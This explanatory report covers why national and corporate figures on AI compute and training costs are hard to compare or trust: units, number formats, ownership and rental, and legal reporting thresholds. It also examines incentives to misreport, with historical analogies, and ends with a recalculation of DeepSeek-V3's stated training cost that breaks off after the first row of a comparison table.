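# Reliability of self-reported national AI compute and training-cost figures

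## What do AI compute and training-cost figures measure?

In AI, compute means computing power, both the chips that train and run models and the arithmetic those chips perform. Some governments publish totals for the compute in their countries. AI companies publish a few figures on how much compute they have and what their models cost to train, and independent groups estimate the rest. Lawmakers have started to base legal duties on these figures because the compute used to train a model roughly indicates its abilities. An agreement between states might one day do the same, and each state's obligations would then depend on figures it had reported itself.

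AI compute and training-cost figures vary considerably in what they count, so no one can judge whether a figure is right without knowing what it counts. A hall with 1,000 AI chips has several correct ratings, and the highest is more than a hundred times the lowest.

### Operations, speed and chip-hours

AI compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication. Training a model means repeatedly adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers inside it, until its outputs improve. Training compute is the total number of operations this takes. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) define it this way for the European Union in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* and describe two ways to calculate it. One uses the number of chips, how long they ran and how fast. The other uses the model's size to work out how many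 operations its training needs.

FLOP/s measures a machine's speed in operations per second. It differs from FLOP, a count of operations, as kilometres per hour differ from kilometres. Writers use the abbreviation FLOPS for both, so a careless reader can mistake a country's computing speed for a model's total computation. China's official figures are in EFLOPS, a unit of speed equal to a billion billion (10^18) operations per second.

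A chip-hour is one AI chip running for one hour. Cloud companies bill by it, so it is the link between compute and money. Getting from chip-hours to FLOP takes one more ingredient:

training compute = number of chips × seconds of running × peak speed per chip × utilisation

Running 1,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip that the field uses as its yardstick, for 30 days takes 720,000 chip-hours. Each chip can perform at most about 989 trillion floating-point operations (FLOP) per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. If the run achieves 40 percent of this maximum, the training compute is about 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP. If it achieves 30 percent, the compute is 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP, although the chip-hours and cost are the same.

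Utilisation in this formula means the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves. It stays well below 100 percent because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from one another. People also use the word for the share of a fleet's chips that are doing any work. The two shares multiply, so if 60 percent of a country's chips are busy and those chips achieve 40 percent of peak speed, the country gets 24 percent of its rated capacity. A national total in EFLOPS is normally the combined peak speed of all the chips, with no adjustment for either kind of utilisation.

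### One thousand chips, six ratings

A chip's peak speed also depends on the number format, which sets how many bits the chip uses to store each number. FP64 uses 64 bits and keeps about sixteen significant digits, which a simulation of an explosion may need. FP16 keeps about three and FP8 about one. AI training works surprisingly well at low precision, and shorter numbers need less circuitry and less data movement to and from memory, so the same chip can process many more of them per second.

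Nvidia's product page for the H100 lists a speed for each number format. The speeds for the AI formats carry an asterisk because they assume "sparsity", a fixed pattern of zeros in the data that lets the chip skip half the multiplications. Training runs seldom meet that condition. The speed without sparsity, called the "dense" speed, is half the listed figure.

| How the chip is rated | One H100, teraFLOP/s | 1,000 H100s, EFLOPS |
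|---|---|---|
| FP64, ordinary circuits | 34 | 0.034 |
| FP64, matrix circuits | 67 | 0.067 |
| FP16, dense | 989 | 0.99 |
| FP16, sparse | 1,979 | 1.98 |
| FP8, dense | 1,979 | 1.98 |
| FP8, sparse | 3,958 | 3.96 |

The total grows 116-fold from the top row to the bottom, although the hardware is the same. Even if only dense speeds and ordinary FP64 circuits are counted, the total is 29 times as high at FP16 as at FP64, and 58 times as high at FP8.

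Speeds from different rows of the table can't be compared directly. El Capitan, an American supercomputer, led the Top500 ranking at about 1.8 EFLOPS, according to The Star's *China's dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates*. The Top500 measures speed in FP64. The table's FP64 rows give 1,000 H100s at best about a twenty-seventh of El Capitan's speed, while the bottom row makes them look more than twice as fast. The table also lists 1,979 twice, as the H100's sparse speed in FP16 and its dense speed in FP8, so a figure of "1,979 teraFLOP/s" quoted without a format could be either.

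Number formats are mostly a problem for capacity figures and matter less for counts of training operations. A model of a given size, trained on a given amount of text, needs roughly the same number of operations whether the developer uses 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, although the 8-bit run finishes sooner.

Researchers usually add up different chips by converting them to H100-equivalents. *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, defines this as a chip's rated speed in 8-bit operations divided by the H100's 1,979 teraFLOP/s in FP8. Amazon's Trainium2, at 1,299 teraFLOP/s, equals about two-thirds of an H100, and Nvidia's newer GB200 equals about two and a half. By this measure, the chips sold worldwide had passed 15 million H100-equivalents when Epoch AI released *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*.

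The conversion specifies the number format, which makes it more informative than a bare total in EFLOPS, but it still compares only the chips' rated speeds in that format. Under an FP8 conversion, a chip that is twice as fast as an H100 in FP8 but no faster in FP16 counts as two H100s, even though a developer who trains in FP16 would get no more arithmetic out of it than out of one.

### Hosted, owned and rented

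Suppose an American cloud company puts 1,000 chips in a Malaysian data centre and rents them all to a Chinese developer. Malaysia hosts the compute, an American firm owns it and a Chinese firm uses it. Each country could truthfully include the chips in its national total. If all three did, the same 1,000 chips would be counted as 3,000 when the totals were added up. If a treaty referred only to "a country's compute", all three could also leave them out.

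Some of the largest developers rent nearly all their compute. OpenAI rents from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic rents mainly from Amazon and Google, with others added in 2026. Epoch AI says the cloud partners own virtually all the capacity these two developers use. A register of owners would therefore show almost no compute for OpenAI, while Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute (yet)* puts OpenAI's use at the end of 2025 at 10 to 15 percent of the world's operating AI compute.

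It can also be unclear whether a developer "uses" the chips that run its models in another company's data centres. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Anthropic's models from their own data centres, and Microsoft does the same with OpenAI's. Epoch AI follows each company's accounts, so it counts these chips for Anthropic, which pays for them, and excludes them for OpenAI, which did not pay for them. This choice may change a developer's total by 10 to 25 percent. It also means that the two companies' totals in the same dataset follow slightly different rules.

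### What a model costs

Cost figures have the same problem, and the gaps are wider. The 30-day run above took 720,000 chip-hours, which would cost $1.44 million to rent at $2 an hour. This is the final-run cost, the rental value of the chip-hours in the one training run that produced the released model. It also changes with the rental price. According to Epoch AI, one-year H100 rentals fell from about $3 an hour in 2023 to the low $2s during 2024, so an identical run became roughly a third cheaper without any advance in methods.

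If an H100 costs $30,000, which is a reasonable assumption, the developer would need $30 million to buy 1,000 of them, before paying for networking, a building or electricity. That is about twenty times the cost of the final run, but it overstates the cost of training one model because the developer can use the same chips to train the next one.

Total development cost includes everything spent to produce the model: the experiments that settled its design, the failed runs, the staff, the data and a proportionate share of the hardware. It can't be calculated from the final run alone, because one developer may have run a handful of small tests first and another a year's worth of large ones. DeepSeek's $5.576 million figure is a final-run cost, and much of the argument about it came from readers who compared it with the other two kinds of cost at other companies.

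Company accounts show annual spending. From press reports of Anthropic's late-2025 projections, Epoch AI estimates that the company's expenses for that year were $9.7 billion, including about $4.1 billion on compute for training and research and $2.7 billion on compute for serving customers. The $4.1 billion covers a year of work on all models, released or not, so, like the $1.44 million, it is not the cost of a single model.

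### Who publishes what

China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology publishes a national total for AI computing power, which The Star reported as 1,882 EFLOPS. The United States publishes no such total, and the private companies that own most of the American infrastructure measure it by different standards. The Star cites outside estimates that put the American share of world capacity between 50 and 75 percent.

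Companies choose what to disclose, and OpenAI has reported its capacity as electrical power: 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and about 1.9 at the end of 2025. It did not make clear whether these figures cover only the computing equipment or the whole site including cooling, which can draw 1.1 to 1.7 times as much. Epoch AI puts a 90% probability on the first reading and converts the 1.9 gigawatts into 1.74 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud spending gives 1.64 million. This agreement supports the 2025 estimate, but the two methods differ more for the end of 2024, giving 384,000 and 506,000.

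Epoch AI bases its estimate of Anthropic's capacity at the same date mainly on a leaked memo that OpenAI, a rival, wrote for its own investors. The memo puts Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. Epoch AI rightly allows a wider margin of error for this estimate.

Anthropic has recently published more about its compute and models. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a breakdown of how the company allocates its compute, and the company plans to let outside evaluators monitor such metrics. In December 2026 its chief science officer published a record of how well successive models predict text in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, remarking that "labs rarely share this kind of data" (Kaplan, 2026). The same article said that most of the company's frontier models used no more than 10^26 FLOP, as the pseudonymous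 backslashN (2026) noted in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter there, pointed out that this covers only "most" of the models Anthropic released during the year. The largest ones could have used more. The public therefore has an upper limit for most of the models, but no model is named and there is no figure for any of them.

### Which laws require developers to report training compute?

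The European Union has the clearest duty in force. *Article 51* of the AI Act, in the European Commission's text consolidated as at 27 July 2026, presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, which classes it as a model with systemic risk. The 1,000 H100s above would take nearly ten months to reach that threshold.

The developer must then notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will, and include the information needed to show that the model qualifies. *Article 52* in the European Commission's text also lets the developer argue that its model is harmless despite its size, and lets the Commission designate a model whose developer did not notify it. The two weeks can start before training ends. Recital 112 of the act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, explains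 that developers allocate compute in advance, so they can know early on how much a run will use. Erben and colleagues propose requiring notification when the developer commits the resources.

*Annex XI* of the EU AI Act, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires technical documentation that covers the compute used in training, the training time and the known or estimated energy consumption. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this requirement applies to general-purpose models, for which the Commission uses 10^23 FLOP as a rule-of-thumb threshold. Some open-source models are exempt, but not those with systemic risk. The duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. Models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

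None of this makes a FLOP figure public. The documentation goes to the Commission's AI Office on request. The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk, but the list need not include each model's compute, and the article that requires it protects trade secrets.

The United States has dropped the reporting requirements it set in Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023). The order required companies to report to the federal government on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of large computing clusters had to report each cluster's existence, location and total computing power. The order also directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who rented machines to train large models.

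The order's threshold for a cluster was a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second, but the clause that set it didn't specify a number format. By the table above, reaching that speed takes about 101,000 H100s in dense FP16 or about 25,000 in sparse FP8. An owner of 50,000 H100s could therefore have argued that the cluster was above or below the threshold. The White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025), a letter to the Speaker of the House, records that a new order revoked this one on 20 January 2025.

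States have since filled part of the gap. California, New York and Illinois have all enacted laws on frontier AI, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's law applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, a count that includes later fine-tuning (the further training of a finished model), according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. If Anthropic's statement is right, most of its 2026 models fall at or under that threshold. In Congress, the three most serious bills on frontier AI were still proposals when *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared them on 4 December 2026.

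### Three faults

A compute or cost figure can mislead in three ways. It can be false, by mistake or on purpose, as when the owner of 1,000 chips reports 2,000. It can be true of a narrow quantity that readers take for a broader one, as when they take $1.44 million in chip rental for the full cost of a model. Or its definition can change between reports. If a ministry rates the same 1,000 chips at 0.99 EFLOPS in FP16 one year and 1.98 EFLOPS in FP8 the next, both figures are correct, but capacity appears to double with no new chips.

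False totals, narrow figures and changed definitions need different remedies. Counting the chips exposes only a false total. For a narrow figure, the reader needs a list of what the publisher left out, and after a change of definition, someone has to recalculate the old years in the new unit. An inspector who counted the chips in the ministry's hall in the second year would find the 1,000 that 1.98 EFLOPS implies, but would not learn that the reported growth wasn't real.

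## Who gains from understating or overstating AI capacity?

A publisher of AI figures can usually choose among several true numbers, and it tends to choose one that suits its audience. A large number appeals to investors but creates problems with export-control officials and treaty inspectors. Many organisations face both audiences, so capacity figures have no general upward or downward bias, and each publisher's situation has to be examined separately.

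### National governments

A high figure helps a government that wants to attract investment or impress its own public. It may also deter a rival that would otherwise hope to pull ahead in military AI. In negotiations, a country with a large share of the world's compute can demand a larger say, since an agreement without it would achieve little.

A government gains from understating its capacity when other states use the figure to impose duties on it. If a treaty's duties grow with capacity, every chip the government reports adds to them. Export controls can encourage either understating or overstating. A government that can't freely buy foreign chips may want to look weak, so that the controlling countries see no threat and relax the controls, or strong, so that they conclude the controls have failed and drop them.

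China's domestic planning rewards high capacity counts. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) wants the country to have 9,800 EFLOPS of intelligent computing capacity, its term for AI computing power, by 2030. According to TechNode's *China targets 9,800 EFLOPS of intelligent computing capacity by 2030* (2026), the plan also calls for 3.8 trillion yuan of investment in information infrastructure over five years and for clusters of 10,000 or more AI chips, some with over 100,000. Capacity at the end of June 2026 was 2,185 EFLOPS, up 177 percent in a year.

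China would reach the target by the end of 2030 if capacity grew about 40 percent a year from mid-2026, and at the recent pace it would get there around the end of 2027. The ministry therefore has little need to invent capacity at present. That could change if chips became scarce, and the easiest way to raise the reported total would then be to change the unit. Rating the same chips in FP8 instead of FP16 would roughly double the total, while the target requires it to grow 4.5-fold.

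MIIT's *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure* (2023), issued with five other government bodies, aimed for more than 300 EFLOPS of total computing power by 2025, with 35 percent of it, or about 105 EFLOPS, in intelligent computing. The growth rate that TechNode reports implies about 790 EFLOPS of intelligent computing in June 2025, more than seven times the target. Either Chinese companies built far faster than the planners expected or the two figures were counted differently, and the totals alone don't show which.

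### Local officials

The local officials who carry out such a plan have more to gain from a high count than the ministry does. MIIT promised to keep publishing a national index of computing power, select model computing centres and name "compute network city" benchmarks. A mayor can win these distinctions by reporting a high figure, and faces no penalty if a foreign analyst later finds that it was too high.

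The plan also calls for closer review of new projects in areas where less than half of the existing data-centre capacity is in use. Idle data centres are a known problem in China, so some local officials have a reason to overstate use as well as capacity. The plan also pushes them to save energy, which gives them a reason to understate electricity use. If an official did all of this, an engineer could notice that the reported power use was surprisingly low for such a large, busy data centre.

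### Laboratories

A laboratory that is raising money or recruiting staff gains from reporting a large fleet of chips. For a single training run, a small figure is often more useful, because a low cost makes the researchers look clever, and a run just below 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP avoids legal duties in the European Union or California, respectively.

Chinese laboratories have a further reason to underreport their compute, because a large training run invites questions about where the chips came from. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in the newsletter ChinaTalk, adjusts for this in its estimate of national demand. It multiplies the 2.788 million chip-hours that DeepSeek disclosed for its V3 model by 1.5 for "likely underreporting", which gives about 4.2 million. The article offers a motive for hiding chip-hours but no evidence that DeepSeek hid any, so the 1.5 is a guess.

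ChinaTalk estimates that China needs at least 558,000 H100-equivalents, including 128,000 for training. Removing the guessed factor of 1.5 would lower that minimum by only about 8 percent, even if the factor applied to the whole training figure. But a factor of 1.5 is large for a claim about one model's cost, and an analyst who applies it to every Chinese laboratory because they share a motive to underreport will be unfair to any that reported honestly.

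### Chip sellers

A chip seller benefits from making its chips look fast to buyers, which is why Nvidia's product page lists speeds that assume sparsity. It also benefits from showing shareholders high sales, but auditors check sales figures and securities law punishes false ones, so a listed company's revenue is among the more reliable numbers in this field.

A chip seller has the opposite incentive with export-control officials. It would rather report few chips going to restricted buyers, and it gains little from learning what its distributors did with the rest. A seller shut out of a country also benefits if officials believe that local manufacturers have already filled the gap, because the controls then appear to reduce sales without achieving anything. Its estimate of a foreign competitor's output therefore deserves more doubt than its own accounts.

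### Rivals and analysts

OpenAI addressed its leaked memo on Anthropic's capacity to investors, who would have welcomed the claim that a competitor had less. Independent analysts have no computing capacity of their own to promote, but many hold views on policy. An advocate of strict export controls can use a low estimate of Chinese compute as proof that the controls work, or a high one as proof that chips are getting past them and they need tightening.

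Analysts can limit their own bias by working separately. Two ChinaTalk writers did so, one counting chips and the other counting workloads, and compared results only at the end. They arrived at 2.7 and 2.8 million H100-equivalents. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the workload estimate depends on the share of China's chips that are busy at a given moment. That estimate is 1.9 million if 30 percent are busy and 5.6 million if 10 percent are. The second article's writer acknowledges that both estimates could be wrong in ways that cancel out.

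### When does misreporting pay?

A simple model covers all of these actors. Someone who cares only about the payoff misreports when

gain > chance of detection × penalty

Suppose a treaty imposes duties costing $500 million a year on any state with more than 1 million H100-equivalents, and fines a state $2 billion for a false report. Misreporting then pays if the chance of detection is below 25 percent. The further a state is from the threshold, the bigger the lie it needs and the more likely outsiders are to catch it. The table uses assumed detection rates of 10 percent for a 5 percent lie and 60 percent for a very large one. Its last two rows cover a different treaty, which imposes no duties and gives states above the threshold a council seat worth $300 million a year.

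| True capacity | False report | Gain | Chance of detection | Expected penalty | Does it pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 million | Just under 1 million, to avoid duties | $500 million | 10% | $200 million | Yes |
| 1.5 million | Just under 1 million, to avoid duties | $500 million | 60% | $1.2 billion | No |
| 0.95 million | Just over 1 million, to get the seat | $300 million | 10% | $200 million | Yes |
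| 0.6 million | Just over 1 million, to get the seat | $300 million | 60% | $1.2 billion | No |

With these numbers, only the states near the threshold lie. The detection chances are invented, but a 5 percent lie is hard to catch in practice. Epoch AI's 90% interval for OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 is too wide to refute a claim of either 1.3 million or 2.1 million H100-equivalents.

A treaty can reduce the temptation to misreport by attaching the seat and the duties to the same threshold. Crossing it would then cost a state a net $200 million. The state with 1.05 million chips would gain only $200 million by hiding some of them, no more than its expected penalty, and the state with 0.95 million would have no reason to exaggerate.

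The model has a large gap, however, because the fine applies only to false numbers, and a state may not need to report one to misrepresent its capacity. If it rents out 100,000 of its 1.05 million chips and persuades the other parties that "capacity" excludes rented chips, it can truthfully report 950,000. The expected penalty is zero, so any gain is enough to make this worthwhile. I therefore expect narrowly scoped figures and changed definitions to be more common than false totals wherever the rules leave room for them.

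### Greece and the 3 percent limit

Greece's budget figures are the best-documented example of government reporting near a threshold. A country that wants to adopt the euro must normally keep its annual government deficit at or below 3 percent of gross domestic product (GDP). EU governments approved Greece's entry in 2000, based on a reported deficit of 1.6 percent for 1999. A new accounting standard later raised that figure to 1.8 percent.

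In March 2004 Greece reported a deficit of 1.7 percent for 2003. It raised the figure to 3.2 percent in May and 4.6 percent in September. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, then reviewed the earlier years with the Greek authorities and published the results that November in the *Report by Eurostat on the Revision of the Greek Government Deficit and Debt Figures*.

| Year | Deficit before the 2004 revision, % of GDP | Deficit after it, % of GDP |
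|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 4.0 | 6.6 |
| 1998 | 2.5 | 4.3 |
| 1999 | 1.8 | 3.4 |
| 2000 | 2.0 | 4.1 |
| 2001 | 1.4 | 3.7 |
| 2002 | 1.4 | 3.7 |
| 2003 | 1.7 | 4.6 |

The revised figures put Greece over the limit in each of these years, including the one that had qualified it for the euro. Eurostat found that the Greek accounts had left out much of the spending on military equipment and some interest on government debt, and had overstated the social security funds' surplus.

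Part of the dispute was about definitions. Greek statisticians had recorded weapons when the armed forces received them, but the deliveries they recorded fell far short of what the state was paying for. The revision counted payments instead. In 2006 Eurostat made delivery the rule for all EU countries, and former Greek ministers took this as vindication. It vindicated them only partly at best, because the rule covered when to record deliveries and the Greek records had also left some out.

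Greece's deficit figures proved unreliable again five years later. In spring 2009 Greece reported a deficit of 5.0 percent for 2008, and Eurostat accepted it. Greece raised the figure to 7.7 percent in October, and it was revised to 9.4 percent in November 2010. For 2009, the government had planned a deficit of 3.7 percent. In October it forecast 12.5 percent, and Eurostat published 13.6 percent in April 2010 and 15.4 percent in November. The rise from 3.7 percent overstates the deception, because the first number was a plan and a recession followed. The 2008 figures are better evidence, because that year had ended before Greece reported its first figure.

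In January 2010 the European Commission's *Report on Greek Government Deficit and Debt Statistics* described severe irregularities in Greece's 2009 reports, including incorrect data and disregard for accounting rules. It also found that Greek institutions left the statistics exposed to political pressure. Eurostat had publicly expressed reservations about Greek data five times since 2004, so the weak point was the penalty rather than detection. The EU had no fine for false deficit statistics until 2011, when it introduced one of up to 0.2 percent of GDP.

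Bond investors eventually imposed a far larger cost, but it fell on later governments and the Greek public. The model above treats a state as one actor that bears its own penalties, but the ministers who report a figure may be long out of office when the penalties come. Their successors benefit from showing how large a deficit they inherited, and both major revisions began within months of an election that changed the governing party.

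### Economic growth and night-time lights

Estimating how common misreporting is requires evidence from more than one country's scandal. Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, looked for it across the world by comparing official growth with the light that satellites record at night. This light is a useful check because growing economies generally emit more of it and finance ministries can't alter the satellite data.

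The study covers 184 countries from 1992 to 2013. It takes GDP from the World Bank and measures autocracy with the ratings of Freedom House, an American organisation that scores political rights and civil liberties. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2024), in *Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression*, set out the main equation, which in simplified notation is

log GDP = country effect + year effect + a × log light + b × autocracy + c × autocracy² + d × (log light × autocracy)

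The country effect absorbs lasting differences between countries, such as a habit of leaving street lamps on, and the year effect absorbs changes common to all countries, such as a new satellite. If d, the number of interest, is positive, the same increase in light goes with a larger increase in reported GDP in an autocracy than in a democracy.

Martinez estimated that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35 percent. An autocracy that grew by 2 percent would therefore report 2.7 percent, according to the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute in its summary of the study, *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. An earlier draft, Martinez (2017), *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator’s GDP Estimates?*, used data from 179 countries through 2008 and estimated the overstatement at 15 to 30 percent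 in the most autocratic regimes.

A positive d doesn't prove lying, because autocracies might grow in ways that produce less light. The draft's stronger evidence is that the gap changes with governments' incentives. It is larger in years of weak growth and in the year before an election, when governments have more to gain from reporting a good number. The World Bank's fund for the poorest countries stops lending on easy terms once national income per head passes a set level, so a country below that level has a reason to understate its income. Among countries that started out eligible, Martinez found the gap only after they had passed the threshold and lost that reason.

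The chance of detection matters too. The gap appears in investment and government spending, which rest on the government's own estimates, but not in private consumption, exports or imports, which can be checked against household surveys or trading partners' records. It is also absent in countries that subscribe to the International Monetary Fund's stricter standard for publishing data, although honest governments may be more likely to subscribe. The trade result suggests that counts of imported AI chips deserve more confidence than counts of chips a country makes for itself, because foreign sellers have their own records.

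One objection to the night-lights method is that its result depends on a few observations. Martinez tested this and found 136 observations whose removal would make d negative, and later researchers found a smaller set of 110 out of 3,895, or 2.8 percent. Rubinstein and Hopkins then proved that removing 28 or fewer would not make d negative. An algorithm picked the 110 for how much their removal would weaken the result, and ordinary gaps in the data would not look like them.

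The light data also have faults. Gibson, an economist at the University of Waikato, notes that the older satellites blurred the images, lacked calibration and could not register differences among the brightest places. Across almost 300 European regions, data from newer satellites had 80 percent more power to predict GDP. In *Illuminating the Global South*, Chiovelli, Michalopoulos and colleagues (2025) partly fix these problems with a corrected series for 1992 to 2023, which predicts local development in poor areas better than the raw data do. But no correction to the sensor helps with activity that emits little light, and Gibson (2025) found that even newer satellites captured farming badly.

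These faults could produce Martinez's result only if they distorted growth differently in autocracies and democracies, for example because autocracies were moving out of farming faster. The Martinez draft tested whether changes in the mix of industries, urbanisation or access to electricity explained the gap, and none did. That answers the most obvious alternative explanations, but it can't exclude one that nobody has measured.

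The hardest objection to the draft's correction concerns China, where it cuts growth between 1992 and 2008 from more than a 3.3-fold increase to slightly under 2.5-fold. *China's GDP Growth May be Understated* (Clark, Pinkovskiy and Sala-i-Martin) also used night-time lights, but concluded that China's growth was probably higher than the official rate. It used the lights to weight several Chinese economic indicators, then combined the indicators into a new estimate. *Chinese Economic Growth Doesn't Appear Overstated* (Clark, Dawson and colleagues, 2017) reports that from 2012 on, this estimate was never appreciably below the official figure.

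The two results cover different years, so both could be right. Martinez estimates an average tendency among autocracies and applies it to China, while Clark and colleagues estimate China's growth directly. An average tendency is a reason to check a country's figures, but it can't establish that a particular figure is false. Likewise, the fact that autocracies tend to exaggerate does not alone justify marking China's computing total down by a third.

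Democracies also exaggerate. Chan, of Queensland University of Technology, used night-time lights to study democracies and found that overstating growth by about 1 percent preceded a 0.5 percent rise in the share of voters who intended to support the government.

### Air-pollution readings before and after automation

Chinese air-pollution records provide a cleaner test because the reporting method changed on a known day. The central government set air-quality targets and rewarded local governments that met them, but relied on those same governments to report the results, as co-author Guojun He explains in VoxDev's *Technology as a tool for governance* (2020). Local officials with computing targets are in much the same position, except that they gain from reporting high numbers rather than low ones.

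China then installed monitors that reported automatically. Cities switched on different days, and Greenstone, He and colleagues (2020), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, ran 654 comparisons of readings just before and just after the change. Changing a city's monitors doesn't make its air dirtier, so a sudden jump in the readings suggests that the reporting changed.

After monitoring was automated, reported levels of PM10, airborne particles up to 10 micrometres across, immediately rose by 35 percent and stayed higher. (The match with Martinez's 35 percent is a coincidence.) If the automatic readings are correct, the earlier ones had been missing about a quarter of the pollution. In the model's terms, automation made false readings much harder to get away with.

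New instruments might read higher than old ones even without cheating, but that is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Greenstone and colleagues found more underreporting in cities where the air had actually been dirtier and officials had more to hide. Poorer cities also underreported more, but this is harder to interpret because they may have had worse equipment as well as stronger motives.

Residents had evidently been relying on the old numbers. Online searches for face masks and air filters increased after automation, and Greenstone and colleagues note in the published version that such searches strongly predict purchases.

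## Was DeepSeek's $5.576 million training cost accurate?

DeepSeek had a motive to report a low training cost, but it published enough detail for outsiders to check much of the figure. DeepSeek is an AI laboratory in Hangzhou that grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that uses AI to trade. In December 2024 it released its V3 model with open weights, along with the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), which breaks the cost down by stage.

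| Stage | H800 chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Context extension | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

Pre-training taught the model to predict text, using 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Context extension taught it to handle long documents, and post-training taught it to answer questions the way users want. Pre-training took about 96 percent of the chip-hours, so any serious error in the total would have to be in the pre-training figure.

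The H800 is a version of the H100 with slower links between chips, which Nvidia made for China after the United States restricted chip exports in 2022. The $2 an hour is DeepSeek's assumption, and it is a fair one, in line with H100 rental prices in 2024. DeepSeek probably didn't pay this rent, because it mostly runs its own data centres, according to *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), an article from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis.

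DeepSeek said in the same paragraph that introduced the figure that it covers "only the official training of DeepSeek-V3" and leaves out earlier research and test runs on the model's design, methods and data.

### How did it become the price of a frontier model?

The first readers mostly made fair comparisons. The software developer Simon Willison compared V3's chip-hours with the 30.84 million that Meta reported for Llama 3.1 405B, a model trained on a similar amount of text. Meta had used 11 times as many, which would have cost about $62 million at $2 an hour. Willison also wrote that it was now possible to train a frontier-class model "for less than $6 million". That is true of the final run, but a reader could easily mistake it for the full cost of developing such a model from scratch.

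Later comparisons were looser. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) put V3's cost at one-fiftieth that of comparable models, which implies that those models cost about $280 million each. That is more than four times what Llama's run would have cost at DeepSeek's own price. Some of the gap could be because the comparable models were more expensive than Llama, but a ratio that large suggests that the comparison was between the cost of DeepSeek's final run and broader costs at other companies.

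On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which was built on V3 and reasons at length before it answers. It roughly matched OpenAI's o1, then one of the best reasoning models. DeepSeek gave no training cost for R1 at the time, so people used V3's. By 27 January DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT as the most downloaded free iPhone app in the United States, according to *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS.

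Nvidia's shares fell 17 percent that day. The company lost about $589 billion in market value, according to Channels TV's *Nvidia Loses Nearly $600bn In Value As Chinese AI Firm Jolts Shares* (2025). NBC DFW described the loss as the biggest drop ever for an American company. Investors also sold shares in other firms that supply AI data centres. Broadcom, which designs chips, fell more than 19 percent, and the American-listed shares of the chip manufacturer TSMC fell more than 15 percent, according to Fortune (2025).

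The cost figure can't have caused the crash alone, because DeepSeek had published it a month earlier and the market had barely reacted. R1's abilities and the app's popularity were new, and together with the earlier figure they seemed to show that a company could reach the frontier with very few chips. Nvidia's share price depended on customers needing a great many. The inference was weak even if $5.576 million had been the whole cost, since a company that learns to train more cheaply can use the savings to train a better model. CSIS notes that Microsoft, Google, Meta and Amazon later announced plans to spend nearly 50 percent more on chips and data centres in 2025 than in 2024, and that Nvidia's shares mostly recovered.

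Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, called it deceptive to price a model by the market cost of renting the chips for its final training run. CSIS agrees with the criticism but argues that DeepSeek itself wasn't being deceptive, because its paper was clear about what the figure included. CSIS makes a small mistake in saying that the figure omits post-training, which DeepSeek's table includes at $10,000.

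### Redoing the calculation

A model's size and the amount of text it learned from determine roughly how many operations its training took. For each token, the model does one multiplication and one addition per weight in use to make its prediction. The training software then needs about four more operations per weight to work out how to adjust it, for a total of about six operations per weight per token.

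V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion for any one token. It is a "mixture-of-experts" model, which means that much of it consists of small sub-networks called experts. In each layer that has them, a routing step sends the token to 8 of 256 experts, and one further expert processes every token. The calculation therefore uses 37 billion:

training compute = 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

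Pre-training took 2.664 million chip-hours, or about 9.6 billion chip-seconds, so

speed per chip = 3.3 × 10^24 ÷ 9.6 × 10^9 ≈ 343 teraFLOP/s

Mistakenly using all 671 billion weights in the calculation would give about 6,200 teraFLOP/s per GPU, which is faster than an H800 can run. An honest report would then look obviously fabricated.

The H800 has the same peak speed as the H100 in the formats used for AI, at 989 teraFLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic and 1,979 in FP8, both without sparsity. V3's chips ran at 343 teraFLOP/s, which is 35 percent of their 16-bit peak or 17 percent of their FP8 peak. Neither percentage is exactly right, because DeepSeek did most of the heavy arithmetic in FP8 but kept some sensitive parts of the model in higher precision. The speed in teraFLOP/s doesn't depend on which peak is used, so it is better for comparing V3 with other models.

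| Model | Weights used per token | Training tokens | Reported chip-hours | Implied speed per chip, teraFLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (pre-training) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 2.664 million | 343 |
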